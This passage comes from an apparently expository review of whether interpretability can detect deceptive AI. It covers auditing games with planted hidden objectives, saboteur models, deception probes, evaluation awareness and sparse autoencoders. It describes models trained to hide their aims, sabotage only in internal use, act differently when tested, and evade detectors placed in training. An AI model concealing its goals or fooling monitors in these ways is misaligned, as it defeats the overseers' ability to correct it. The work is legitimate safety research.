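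He wanted the companies to look for deception anyway, because the first deceptive models might be bad at it. One might have such a short time horizon that it acts against its developers at the first chance, even with poor odds. Another might break out of what it believes is a simulation and find itself in a second one. Others might hide their deception so poorly that simple tools could detect it. He also suggested testing for precursors, such as whether a model trained to be helpful tries to avoid being shut down. If precursors appeared more often with one training method than another, developers could switch methods before deception appeared. He expected almost all direct searches in 2022 to find nothing, and he thought that was how safety testing should go.

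### Practising on models with planted faults

To measure any of this, researchers needed a model whose fault they already knew. Hubinger had proposed making such models in August 2021, in a plan for Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation. The plan adapted the auditing game from Olah's team to language models, with three people taking part. A judge specifies how the model should behave, such as completing text as an average person on the internet would. An attacker modifies a large language model to violate the specification as badly as possible without getting caught. An auditor then describes the fault, and the judge scores the description.

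The auditor may inspect the model's internals and run it on almost any input, but may not see its training data or the original model. Hubinger allowed ordinary testing because he wanted evidence that interpretability tools add something to it, and banning it would have ruled out the comparison. Suppose the attacker trains the model on media from one side of the political spectrum. An auditor who reports only that the model talks about politics too much has found part of the fault and gets a medium-low score. If the attacker instead teaches the model the wrong capital cities, an auditor who inspects its stored facts and reports that they are consistently wrong gets a high score.

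The second, more ambitious step was to replace the human auditor with another language model. Researchers would modify many models, pair each one with a correct description of its fault, and train the automated auditor on the pairs. Once it produced sensible reports, people would score them and train it further on the scores. Hubinger expected the automated auditor to be much worse than a human at first. He was very pessimistic about catching a deceptive model after training, so he valued the game mainly for what it would teach about overseeing a model during training.

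Anthropic reported a full-scale version nearly four years later, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A red team trained a version of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective concerned reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that include chocolate even where it does not belong. The team used documents written by a model to teach Claude that reward models made these errors, and then trained Claude to exploit 47 of them.

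The red team used the remaining five errors to check whether it had created the objective it intended. The model showed a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including exploiting errors it had not been trained on. This is unusually good evidence about a model's objective, because only the belief about reward models connects the behaviours. A model that had merely learned 47 separate behaviours would not be expected to exploit other errors. By default the model readily stated that its aim was to get high scores, so the red team also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour.

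After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth had no access to the training data and failed. Hubinger's rules would have denied every team the data, so the three successes do not show that auditors could win his version of the game. The teams' access to the model also varied, so it is hard to tell from one failure how much each restriction mattered.

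The fastest team needed one researcher working for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then searched the sparse autoencoder features it activated. One feature responded to text about errors in reward models, and the passages that activated it led the researcher to the relevant training documents.

Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first, since the method seemed to extract information the model was deliberately withholding. They then tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks training documents by how closely their meaning matches a query. It found the documents equally well when given the same sentence as the query. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the team might have succeeded without learning anything from the model's internals.

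A second comparison favoured interpretability. Suppose an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why. Searching the training data for the recipe turns up other recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes it are about errors in reward models. By turning these features on and off, the researchers could establish that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is close to what Nanda's argument needs, because the model's internals contained the reason for its odd behaviour even though the model would not disclose it.

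The model was also a relatively easy target. Its training data contained a written explanation of its fault, which auditors of a real model could not count on. It had learned about the errors from synthetic documents, and investigator agents have since audited models trained that way more successfully than models trained on demonstrations of the bad behaviour. More thorough training against confessing makes audits even harder. The red team had also trained the model to keep its secret, so the audit did not test a model that had come to deceive its developers without being deliberately trained to. Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability is valuable for alignment audits in practice.

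### Automated auditors and saboteurs

Anthropic next tried the second half of Hubinger's plan. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that carry out parts of an audit on their own. The first, the investigator, combines conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools, and is the only one that plays something like the full auditing game. The second writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and the third holds hundreds of parallel conversations with a model to look for concerning behaviour.

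According to Anthropic's summary, 88% of the tests written by the second agent measured what they were supposed to, and the third agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Anthropic used the third agent in its assessment of Claude 4. But both results concern examinations of behaviour, which a deceptive model could defeat in the ways described above. Only the investigator's success rate bears on Nanda's argument, and one overview of the work puts it at 13% on the auditing game. An agent with that success rate could still be useful to an auditor who can run it often and check what it reports, but its failure to find anything could not justify clearing a model.

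In another approach, Anthropic has trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. It tested them in settings very unlike their training, such as uncovering misalignment that researchers had introduced through fine-tuning. An auditor could ask such a system what the activations represent without first reverse engineering a circuit. The auditor would still have to decide whether to believe a model's answer, though researchers can at least check the system on models whose faults they know.

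In 2026 Anthropic tested its own procedures with a blind auditing game. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, making unwanted changes that break code, or answering questions unhelpfully. The models generally did this only when Anthropic's staff used them internally. Unlike the chocolate recipes, this design tests whether an audit can catch a model that behaves badly only in a particular setting, a pattern that makes ordinary testing unreliable. Anthropic called the models "overt" saboteurs because it had not trained them to disguise their sabotage or evade the audit. Missing them would therefore be a serious failure, but catching them would not show that the audit could catch a model that was trying to hide.

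### Probes and evaluation awareness

Full reverse engineering is not the only way to look for deception inside a model. A researcher can also collect a model's activations while it gives honest and deceptive answers, and train a probe to tell them apart. In the simplest case the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that deceptive answers get high scores. The developer then flags any answer whose score passes a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied probes of this kind for strategic deception in February 2025. The computation costs almost nothing, so a company could run it on every answer a deployed model gives. Nanda, who had by then moved to Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, that he had become "a big convert to probes". He called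 them really simple and boring, and said that they actually work.

An auditor can use a probe without knowing which circuit produces the deception or what the model's other features mean. But training the probe requires examples of deception, and these have to come from cases that people can already recognise. A probe might learn what a model's activations look like when researchers have told it to lie, and miss a model that deceives people for its own reasons. It would also have nothing to detect in Hubinger's model, which has no further plan and behaves well because that is a good general strategy.

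A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Researchers have applied probes to a version of BERT, an older language model, in which every weight was random. The model had learned nothing, yet the probes still found highly statistically significant explanations for how it judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. Statistical significance is therefore not enough to validate a deception probe. At a minimum, researchers should also check the probe against a random network and test it on kinds of deception that it was not trained on.

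Interpretability can also make behavioural tests more trustworthy. Many models can tell when someone is testing them (evaluation awareness) and may behave well for that reason. If researchers find the direction in a model's activations that represents "this is a test", they can subtract it while the model runs and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic used this technique, called activation steering, on one of its Claude Sonnet models. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited the result as a lesson for his own team, because the simple steering had proved more effective than more complex methods.

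Steering is less vulnerable to the objections of 2022 because researchers only have to find the model's representation of being tested, not a deceptive thought. They can produce as many examples of tests as they like. If the model behaves worse with that representation suppressed, this suggests that its earlier good results depended partly on recognizing the test. If it behaves the same, it may still be recognizing the test despite the suppression. Steering also doesn't help with a model that waits for a signal nobody can produce, such as the factors of Christiano's number.

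### What Nanda gave up in 2025

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025, Nanda revised the hope behind his 2022 entry. Amodei had recently published an essay arguing that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful AI systems highly reliable. Nanda had once believed this, and also the stronger claim that interpretability was the only such way, but he now rejected both. He first wrote the post as a reply to the stronger claim, then corrected it after rereading the essay and finding that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

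Nanda still found the starting point compelling, since a sophisticated AI can say whatever people want to hear, and faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he objected that people had used this argument to hold behavioural tests and interpretability to different standards. They demanded near-certainty from behavioural tests, then assumed that interpretability could provide it. He tentatively defined high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expected neither approach to reach that for a superintelligent system without a breakthrough.

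Most of Nanda's reasons would apply even to a model that wasn't trying to hide anything. Superposition spreads features across many neurons, and sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with errors and miss some features. Researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and half-learned behaviours alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part, but said he could not be sure. Deliberate concealment came last on his list. He kept a weaker form of the old argument, that hiding one's thoughts might be harder than faking one's outputs, but thought a smart AI could perhaps learn to do it.

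His hardest problem was proving that something is absent. An auditor who has explained 99% of a model still has to worry that the deception is in the other 1%. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covered. A third doubted that leaving out the rest would work with current tools, because a sparse autoencoder's version of the activations can carry information that the labels on its features do not capture. For example, the exact strength of a feature labelled "chocolate" might encode something else.

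A different comment supported the old argument. In experiments such as the hidden-objective audit, simple questions and prompts often get a model to reveal its secret. The commenter suspected this works because researchers have put little effort into shaping what those models say. Companies put far more into making a commercial chatbot sound friendly, so its words might become less informative while its activations stayed as revealing as before. If so, experiments with planted faults would understate the value of looking inside. Researchers could test this by shaping a test model's outputs much more heavily and seeing which methods failed first.

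Nanda did not want the field to abandon interpretability. He expected a probe that takes little compute to be a good first layer of monitoring, with slower checks run when it flags something. He also thought auditors could use other interpretability tools to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then confirm them by other means. These uses would be most valuable for systems that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent. He allowed that large numbers of automated AI researchers might one day make progress he could not foresee. He was more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought auditors would learn little from failing to find misalignment.

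## Can a model be made safe by listing its dangerous features?

Testers cannot try every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. Enumerative safety is the hope that auditors could check all of the model's features instead. If everything the model does is built from a few million features, auditors could read a description of each one. Finding no dangerous features would then be evidence that the model is safe, because they would have checked them all.

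Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered a complete list of features part of the most promising path they could see to ruling out harmful behaviour. They did not expect the list to settle the matter alone. A model that understands people will have features for deception, since it needs them to follow the plot of a detective novel. The team hoped to show instead that such features play no part in certain circuits. If $D$ is the set of all features that represent deception, and $C$ is the set of circuits that determine what the model tells its users, auditors would want to establish that

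$$\forall f \in D, \; \forall c \in C: \; f \text{ takes no part in } c$$

If $D$ is missing even one feature, the auditors have not established this.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) called this approach a "north star" for his team's research. He noted that machine learning normally concerns average behavior, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. A complete set of features might give researchers a finite list to check. He also called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

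### Why superposition hides the list

If every feature had its own neuron, auditors could list the features by going through the neurons. Superposition prevents this. Elhage and colleagues studied it in tiny networks whose features they knew, because they had invented them. Each network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

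Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when many features were active at once, but they stored more when features were rare, using directions that were not at right angles to each other.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features, which stand for dogs, Latin and chess. The best arrangement, if the three are equally important and equally rare, is an equilateral triangle. Dogs get the direction (1, 0), Latin gets (−0.5, 0.87) and chess gets (−0.5, −0.87). With $b$ set to zero, the network recovers the following:

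| What the text contains | Activity of the two neurons | What the network recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | Dogs at full strength |
| Latin | (−0.5, 0.87) | Latin at full strength |
| Dogs and Latin | (0.5, 0.87) | Both at half strength |
| All three | (0, 0) | Nothing |

The network makes no mistakes when the features occur one at a time. If each of the three occurs independently in 5% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 0.7%, so adding the third feature causes few mistakes.

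An auditor who sees only the neurons is much worse off. Neither neuron stands for one thing, and the second goes up for Latin and down for chess. If the auditor somehow found the direction for dogs, subtracting it would leave the other features intact only if they were at right angles to it. Here the subtraction leaves Latin at (0, 0.87) and chess at (0, −0.87), which lie in opposite directions along one line, and neither is the feature's true direction. The auditor also can't infer the number of features from the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions to store five features, each active 5% of the time, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon.

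Large language models benefit greatly from packing several features into each neuron, because many of the things they learn about are very rare. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models had learned about several members of the research team, whose names presumably made up far less than one in a million tokens. The rarer features are, the more of them a network can fit into each neuron. This makes auditing harder, because a feature that activates only when the model has a chance to seize power would presumably be among the rarest.

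Elhage and colleagues saw two main ways to deal with superposition, and thought a mixture of them might also work. Developers could train models without it. A penalty on activity was enough to do this in the toy networks, but it made them perform worse, and the drop in performance might be large for a language model. Alternatively, researchers could leave the model as it is and work out afterwards which directions stand for features, as sparse autoencoders try to do. The team expected both approaches to be very difficult for modern language models. They rejected the easier option of studying a model on one narrow kind of text, where the active features are often at right angles, because safety claims have to hold for every kind of text.

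The networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" switched abruptly between having superposition and having none, which gives some hope that superposition can be eliminated completely rather than just reduced.

### Is a dangerous model made of dangerous features?

Segerie thought the plan would fail even if researchers solved superposition, because a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature for guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. He compared features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the molecules they form are dangerous. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably includes features for the date, its location and what its users need. Each is harmless, and removing them would make the model worse at its job.

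This objection undermines the plan's main attraction, that features are few enough to check. A model with a million features has about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of three. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), networks have many more features than neurons, but the number of patterns in which features can be active is far greater. If the danger lies in the patterns, auditors again have too many cases to check one by one. Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this by asking which circuits a feature takes part in, but then auditors have to understand the circuits as well as the list of features.

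Some of the danger may lie outside the model. Segerie gave the example of a system that follows whatever instructions it finds in a recipe book, so that nobody could predict its actions from its internals alone. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is dangerous, because the deception comes from pressure to get results and from the system's interactions with the world. Suppose a model writes thousands of product descriptions and keeps the ones that sell best. If misleading descriptions sell better, the model will end up misleading customers, even if no feature for deception was ever active.

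In August 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued more generally that a system may not be interpretable even if each of its parts is. He understood how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for the processor, and how to program and train a neural network. But he did not understand what goes on inside a trained network, which is built entirely from these parts. He therefore doubted that a company could solve the problem by hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each, because the hard part would be combining their results.

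One reader replied that people build complicated systems out of understandable parts all the time, and that these systems remain understandable. That is true when engineers choose the parts and connections to keep the system understandable, but training doesn't optimize for this. Another reader pointed out that engineers who know how a transistor behaves can stop thinking about its physics and reason about memory and processors instead. Wentworth's example shows that knowledge of the parts is not enough, but not that researchers could manage without it. Olah wanted to use features as engineers use transistors, as a foundation for higher-level descriptions.

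Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected in 2022 that complex systems are generally hard to reduce to their parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues more specifically that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation simple enough for people to follow will tend to leave out these cases, which are often where the risks arise.

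Olah's best reply to worries about complexity is that features seem to be organised. He compared a model to a large database, which has too many entries to read but can still be understood through its structure. Some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language, so an auditor might describe the whole family with two variables. Related neurons in vision models also seem to be grouped by how strongly they are connected. But most of Olah's examples came from vision models, because superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models. Grouping features into families also helps least with AI Frontiers' objection, because a description of what the members share may omit the exceptions.

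The exceptions would be less of a problem if researchers could shorten the description without losing anything. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a conversation with Segerie, Lucius Bushnaq said he was looking for a description simpler than the network but equivalent to its low-level behaviour. Whether one exists for a large language model depends on how much of the network's detail is redundant.

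### How long would a full explanation be?

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, that an explanation could be 1,000 times shorter than the model, and that a word carries about 10 bits of information. Counting each parameter as one bit, this gives

$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bits}}{1{,}000 \times 10 \text{ bits per word}} = 10^8 \text{ words}$$

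That is 100 million words, or 200,000 pages of 500 words each. This estimate is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. If each parameter carried eight bits of useful information, for example, the explanation would be 1.6 million pages long.

Someone would first have to write the 200,000-page explanation, but people could then read it. At 250 words a minute, it would take one person about 6,700 hours, or a hundred people just under two working weeks. But each of the hundred would have read only 1% of it, so nobody would be well placed to notice that something on page 300 becomes dangerous in combination with something on page 150,000, which is Wentworth's problem again.

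Charlie Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, doubted that researchers could fully explain a network by identifying its features one by one. He accepted that they can work out how a network detects curves, and imagined them moving on to fur and noses until they could explain how it tells dogs from cats. He expected this to fail because networks "leak". Many parts are weakly connected to many others, and these weak connections matter to the network's success. Researchers would find the big, obvious flows of information but miss the small adjustments on top of them, and the still smaller adjustments on top of those. If they tested their explanation by swapping the network's perception of dogs and cats, the swap would be brittle, and information would get through by routes they had missed.

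A reader replied that 20% of the circuits probably do 80% of the work, and that deception should be among them because deception requires coordination across much of the network. Steiner answered that this depends on how one measures work. The circuits that most improve a language model's predictions may be easy to find, but a lot of important thinking goes into the last hundredth of a bit of improvement.

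Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to quantify this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue in which he and his colleague Buck Shlegeris debated with Nanda. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measuring how much of the model's performance remains, relative to a crude baseline such as replacing the part's output with its average. Measured this way, even GPT-2, a small and much less capable model, achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over the baseline. Greenblatt roughly calculated that an explanation that preserved less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserved 90% might therefore cover only what a weaker and safer model also does.

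Nanda called this a compelling point but doubted that explanations had to reach 99% to be useful. He thought the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were concentrated in a few places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. His best example of an explanation that covered all kinds of text was for one attention head in the smallest version of GPT-2. That explanation accounted for 77% of what the head contributed, and a more specific version of the explanation accounted for 30% to 40%. He was fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety, which he thought would require explanations to reach something like 99.9%.

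The sceptics in the dialogue thought even a complete explanation of a model would not be enough. Researchers might turn the whole model into a huge program in which every variable had a clear meaning, but unless the program was very cleanly organised, unforeseen interactions between the variables could still amount to a plan to deceive people. The sceptics doubted that such work, even if it went well, would make them more than ten times as confident that a model was not deceptively aligned. That would still be a valuable improvement. If the odds of deceptive alignment were one to four before the audit, they would be one to forty afterwards.

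### Could AIs interpret other AIs?

If people cannot write or check 200,000 pages, AI systems might do it. Nanda's longlist included this idea, and Olah thought it had a significant chance of turning out to be very important. AI was improving exponentially, so using AI might be the best way for interpretability to keep up.

In May 2023, OpenAI published the first large experiment of this kind on a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and asked it to describe what made the neuron fire. They then gave GPT-4 only the description, asked it to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2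 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

The experiment showed that an AI system could produce descriptions of hundreds of thousands of components. The low scores had several possible causes, including GPT-4's limitations, but superposition was probably one of them, since a neuron that responds to unrelated things has no short, accurate description. Olah wrote two weeks later that this kind of automation would still require researchers to solve superposition. Segerie was less impressed because researchers had been labelling neurons in vision models automatically for years, and he could not see that this had changed how anyone made vision systems safer.

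High scores can also mislead. A commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* described a check in which Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. The automated descriptions scored about as well as those for a trained transformer, possibly because many features of the random network respond to a single token and are easy to describe. A description can score well by predicting when a feature is active, even if the model doesn't use the feature for anything.

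Olah's main reservation was that auditors who rely on one AI system to tell them whether another is safe need a reason to trust the first. He thought there were probably clever ways around this, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. For example, if human feedback taught the audited model to please people, an interpreter trained with human feedback may have the same flaw and produce the report that the auditors would like to read. Olah therefore wanted researchers to aim for interpretability that people could do entirely by themselves, though he accepted that this might not be enough. He also saw a possible middle ground, in which AI systems speed up the work and people verify the important parts. Since then, researchers have built AI agents that investigate models on their own, including the auditing agents described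 above.

### How complete are the lists from sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations $a$ as a sum of features:

$$a = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction in the learned dictionary, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. The error $e$ is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. An auditor learns nothing about what is in $e$ from reading the dictionary.

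The method worked on large models sooner than many sceptics had expected. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, deception and power-seeking. They warned against treating the last two as alarming in themselves, because a model that can represent lying does not necessarily lie.

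Even the largest dictionary was a very incomplete list of the model's features. About 65% of its 34 million entries were never active. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list. They also thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had taken, which is a serious problem for enumerative safety.

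Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This result is close to what Greenblatt had worried about, that explanations would cover a weaker model and miss what made the stronger one different.

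Two findings from 2025 raised doubts about whether there is one correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss. They also broke features into parts and found, for example, that a feature for Einstein consisted of parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. An auditor who finds nothing dangerous in one dictionary might therefore find something dangerous in another.

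A commenter on the 2023 dialogue explained how an accurate list of features could still misdescribe the model. In the commenter's example, a model draws animals using fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might find features for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one might add fat giraffes. But the part of the model that draws doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty variables by hand, it could draw a unicorn even though the list has no unicorn feature. By analogy, a model might combine its variables into a dangerous plan it has never made before, and auditors who had read every feature would have no warning.

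Another commenter thought this was less likely in a language model, which does a vast number of tasks. If the dictionary must also cover Latin grammar and programming, it has no room for a separate entry for every animal, so it may have to use the shared variables. Some evidence also suggests that the features reflect something the model has learned. When a third commenter's team randomised the weights of a small language model, most of the features they found had no obvious meaning, and the clearest ones responded to particular tokens.

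Researchers are still pursuing the approach. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, treats how to divide a network into parts as an unsolved problem. This is difficult partly because some features are not single directions. In some language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, which a dictionary of directions can break into pieces. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, methods related to sparse autoencoders can still find such shapes or describe them locally. Auditors would then have to inspect a list of shapes as well as directions, and would still need a way to know when the list was complete.

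## Can interpretability improve training?

The plans in the last two sections use interpretability to inspect a trained model. Four entries in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* propose using it during training, to change what the model learns. Developers could reward a model for its reasons as well as its answers, check its internals at each stage of a recursive training scheme, penalise it whenever a tool detects a fault, or intervene before it becomes able to hide its faults. The obvious danger is Goodharting, since the model may learn to avoid detection while keeping the fault.

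### Rewarding the right reasons

Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A model that agrees with a user because the user is right gets the same rating as one that agrees because users like agreement. Nanda suggested that people could use interpretability to train models to do "the right things for the right reasons". His one-sentence entry describes no procedure, but researchers have since tried several.

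*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which correct answers on the training data don't show how a model reached them. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. They trained an image classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds, using 2,066 pictures in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. A classifier could label all of these pictures correctly from the background alone. The researchers then tested their classifier on all four combinations of bird and background. After ordinary training, it was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination.

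The researchers next found the direction $v$ in the classifier's activations along which land backgrounds differ from water backgrounds. If $s(z)$ is the classifier's score for "water bird" when its activations are $z$, the simplest of their penalties is

$$(\nabla s(z) \cdot v)^2$$

The penalty is the squared rate at which the score changes as the activations move along $v$. The classifier can still represent the background, but is discouraged from using it to decide. With penalties of this kind, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

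They also tried the method on OLMo 3, an open language model. One stage of its training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, makes the model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. An AI judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones, so people reading the answers would have had little to mark down. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs helped only slightly. Penalising the model for relying on a sycophancy direction kept its sycophancy at about the earlier level, and the model still gained the other abilities this stage teaches. Some other versions of the penalty failed, but the successful one is good evidence for Nanda's entry, because feedback on the answers could not have done the same.

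In both experiments the researchers knew the wrong reason in advance. They relaxed this requirement in a third experiment, on chest X-rays. A classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs can instead learn to detect the drain that doctors insert to treat them. A language model described what each of 120 sparse autoencoder features highlighted in the images, and scored how irrelevant each feature was to the diagnosis. Penalising the classifier for relying on the most irrelevant features worked about as well as training on balanced data, and sometimes better. But training on balanced data gave an accuracy of only 56% on the group of patients for which the classifier was least accurate, and the language model had to know enough medicine to judge which features were irrelevant.

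Interpretability can also supply feedback that would otherwise cost too much. A grader checking a long answer has to search the web for each factual claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B to predict such a grader's verdicts, then rewarded the model for retractions and corrections that the probes rated highly. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much to run as the grader. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. The rest came from detecting and correcting claims while the model was answering.

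### Checking each step of a recursive scheme

Informed oversight is meant for models too capable for people to supervise alone. Nanda's example of a recursive scheme was iterated amplification, in which each model helps a person train a stronger one. If each model is aligned and helps the person check the next, the series might stay aligned. The checks have to be informed because a capable model can have information about its answer that its overseer lacks. For example, a model asked for an original story might copy one from an obscure book. The overseer could read the story carefully and still give it a high score, but might detect the copying by examining the model's internals.

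Small failures add up in such a series. Suppose that each step has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model and that the check catches nine in ten of them. The chance that one gets through is 1% per step, but over 20 steps it is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

One failure may be enough, because the misaligned model would then help to check its successor.

Overseers would also need tools that keep working from one model to the next. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports encouraging results. It trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. The probes ranked requests about as accurately as they had on the base models, even though the direction they were reading had rotated by up to 35°. But they flagged 29% to 42% of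 harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. The successors were also ordinary variants of their base models, whereas each model in a recursive scheme would be more capable than the last.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a worse result, from Taufeeque and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Afterwards, a deception probe had an AUROC of 0.261, although nobody had trained the model against the probe. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. This probe had become misleading, usually rating the honest answer as more deceptive.

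In related experiments, *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that a model could still contain the information that a probe failed to detect. Probes trained only on examples in which the model complied with instructions scored near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples scored a perfect 1. An overseer could therefore repair a broken probe between steps, but only with examples already known to be deceptive. In a recursive scheme, such examples would become harder to collect as the models became more capable.

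### Putting a detector in the loss function

The most direct proposal is to include the tool's verdict in the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda D(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model does its task, and $D$ is the detector's score for something unwanted, such as deception. Developers choose $\lambda$ to set how much the score counts. Nanda listed two versions. In the ambitious one, the tool is so good that training cannot produce a model that fools it. In the other, a model could learn to fool the tool, but this would be hard enough that training would favour an aligned model.

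An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that deception lowers the model's task loss from 1.0 to 0.6, and that hiding the deception from the detector adds $c$ to the loss, perhaps because hiding uses some of the model's capacity.

| What the model learns | Task loss | Detector's score | Total loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Deception that the detector finds | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
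| Deception that the detector misses | 0.6 + c | 0 | 0.6 + c |

Deception has the lowest loss without the detector. Adding the detector gives honesty the lowest loss if $c$ is greater than 0.4, and hidden deception the lowest loss if $c$ is smaller. The ambitious version assumes that no model fits the third row, while the modest version assumes only that $c$ is large. Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't help with the third row, because the detector's score there is zero.

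Christiano and Hubinger had worked on a more elaborate way to train on a model's internals in 2019, called relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model to behave well on them. This can't fix a model that waits for the factors of a huge number, because nobody can write the input. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe a kind of input, such as "a text that contains the factors". An overseer then estimates what the model would do. If the description is $\alpha$ and $x$ is an input the model might receive once it is in use, training minimises

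$$P(x \text{ fits } \alpha) \times P(\text{the model behaves unacceptably on } x \mid x \text{ fits } \alpha)$$

The overseer might, for example, activate the part of the model that registers a successful check of the factors, and see what the model does next. This requires interpretability tools good enough to identify that part. Researchers have since tried a simpler, related method, in which they disturb a model's activations and train it to behave well anyway. This can make a model robust to the disturbances they try, but those may not include the one that would trigger its deception.

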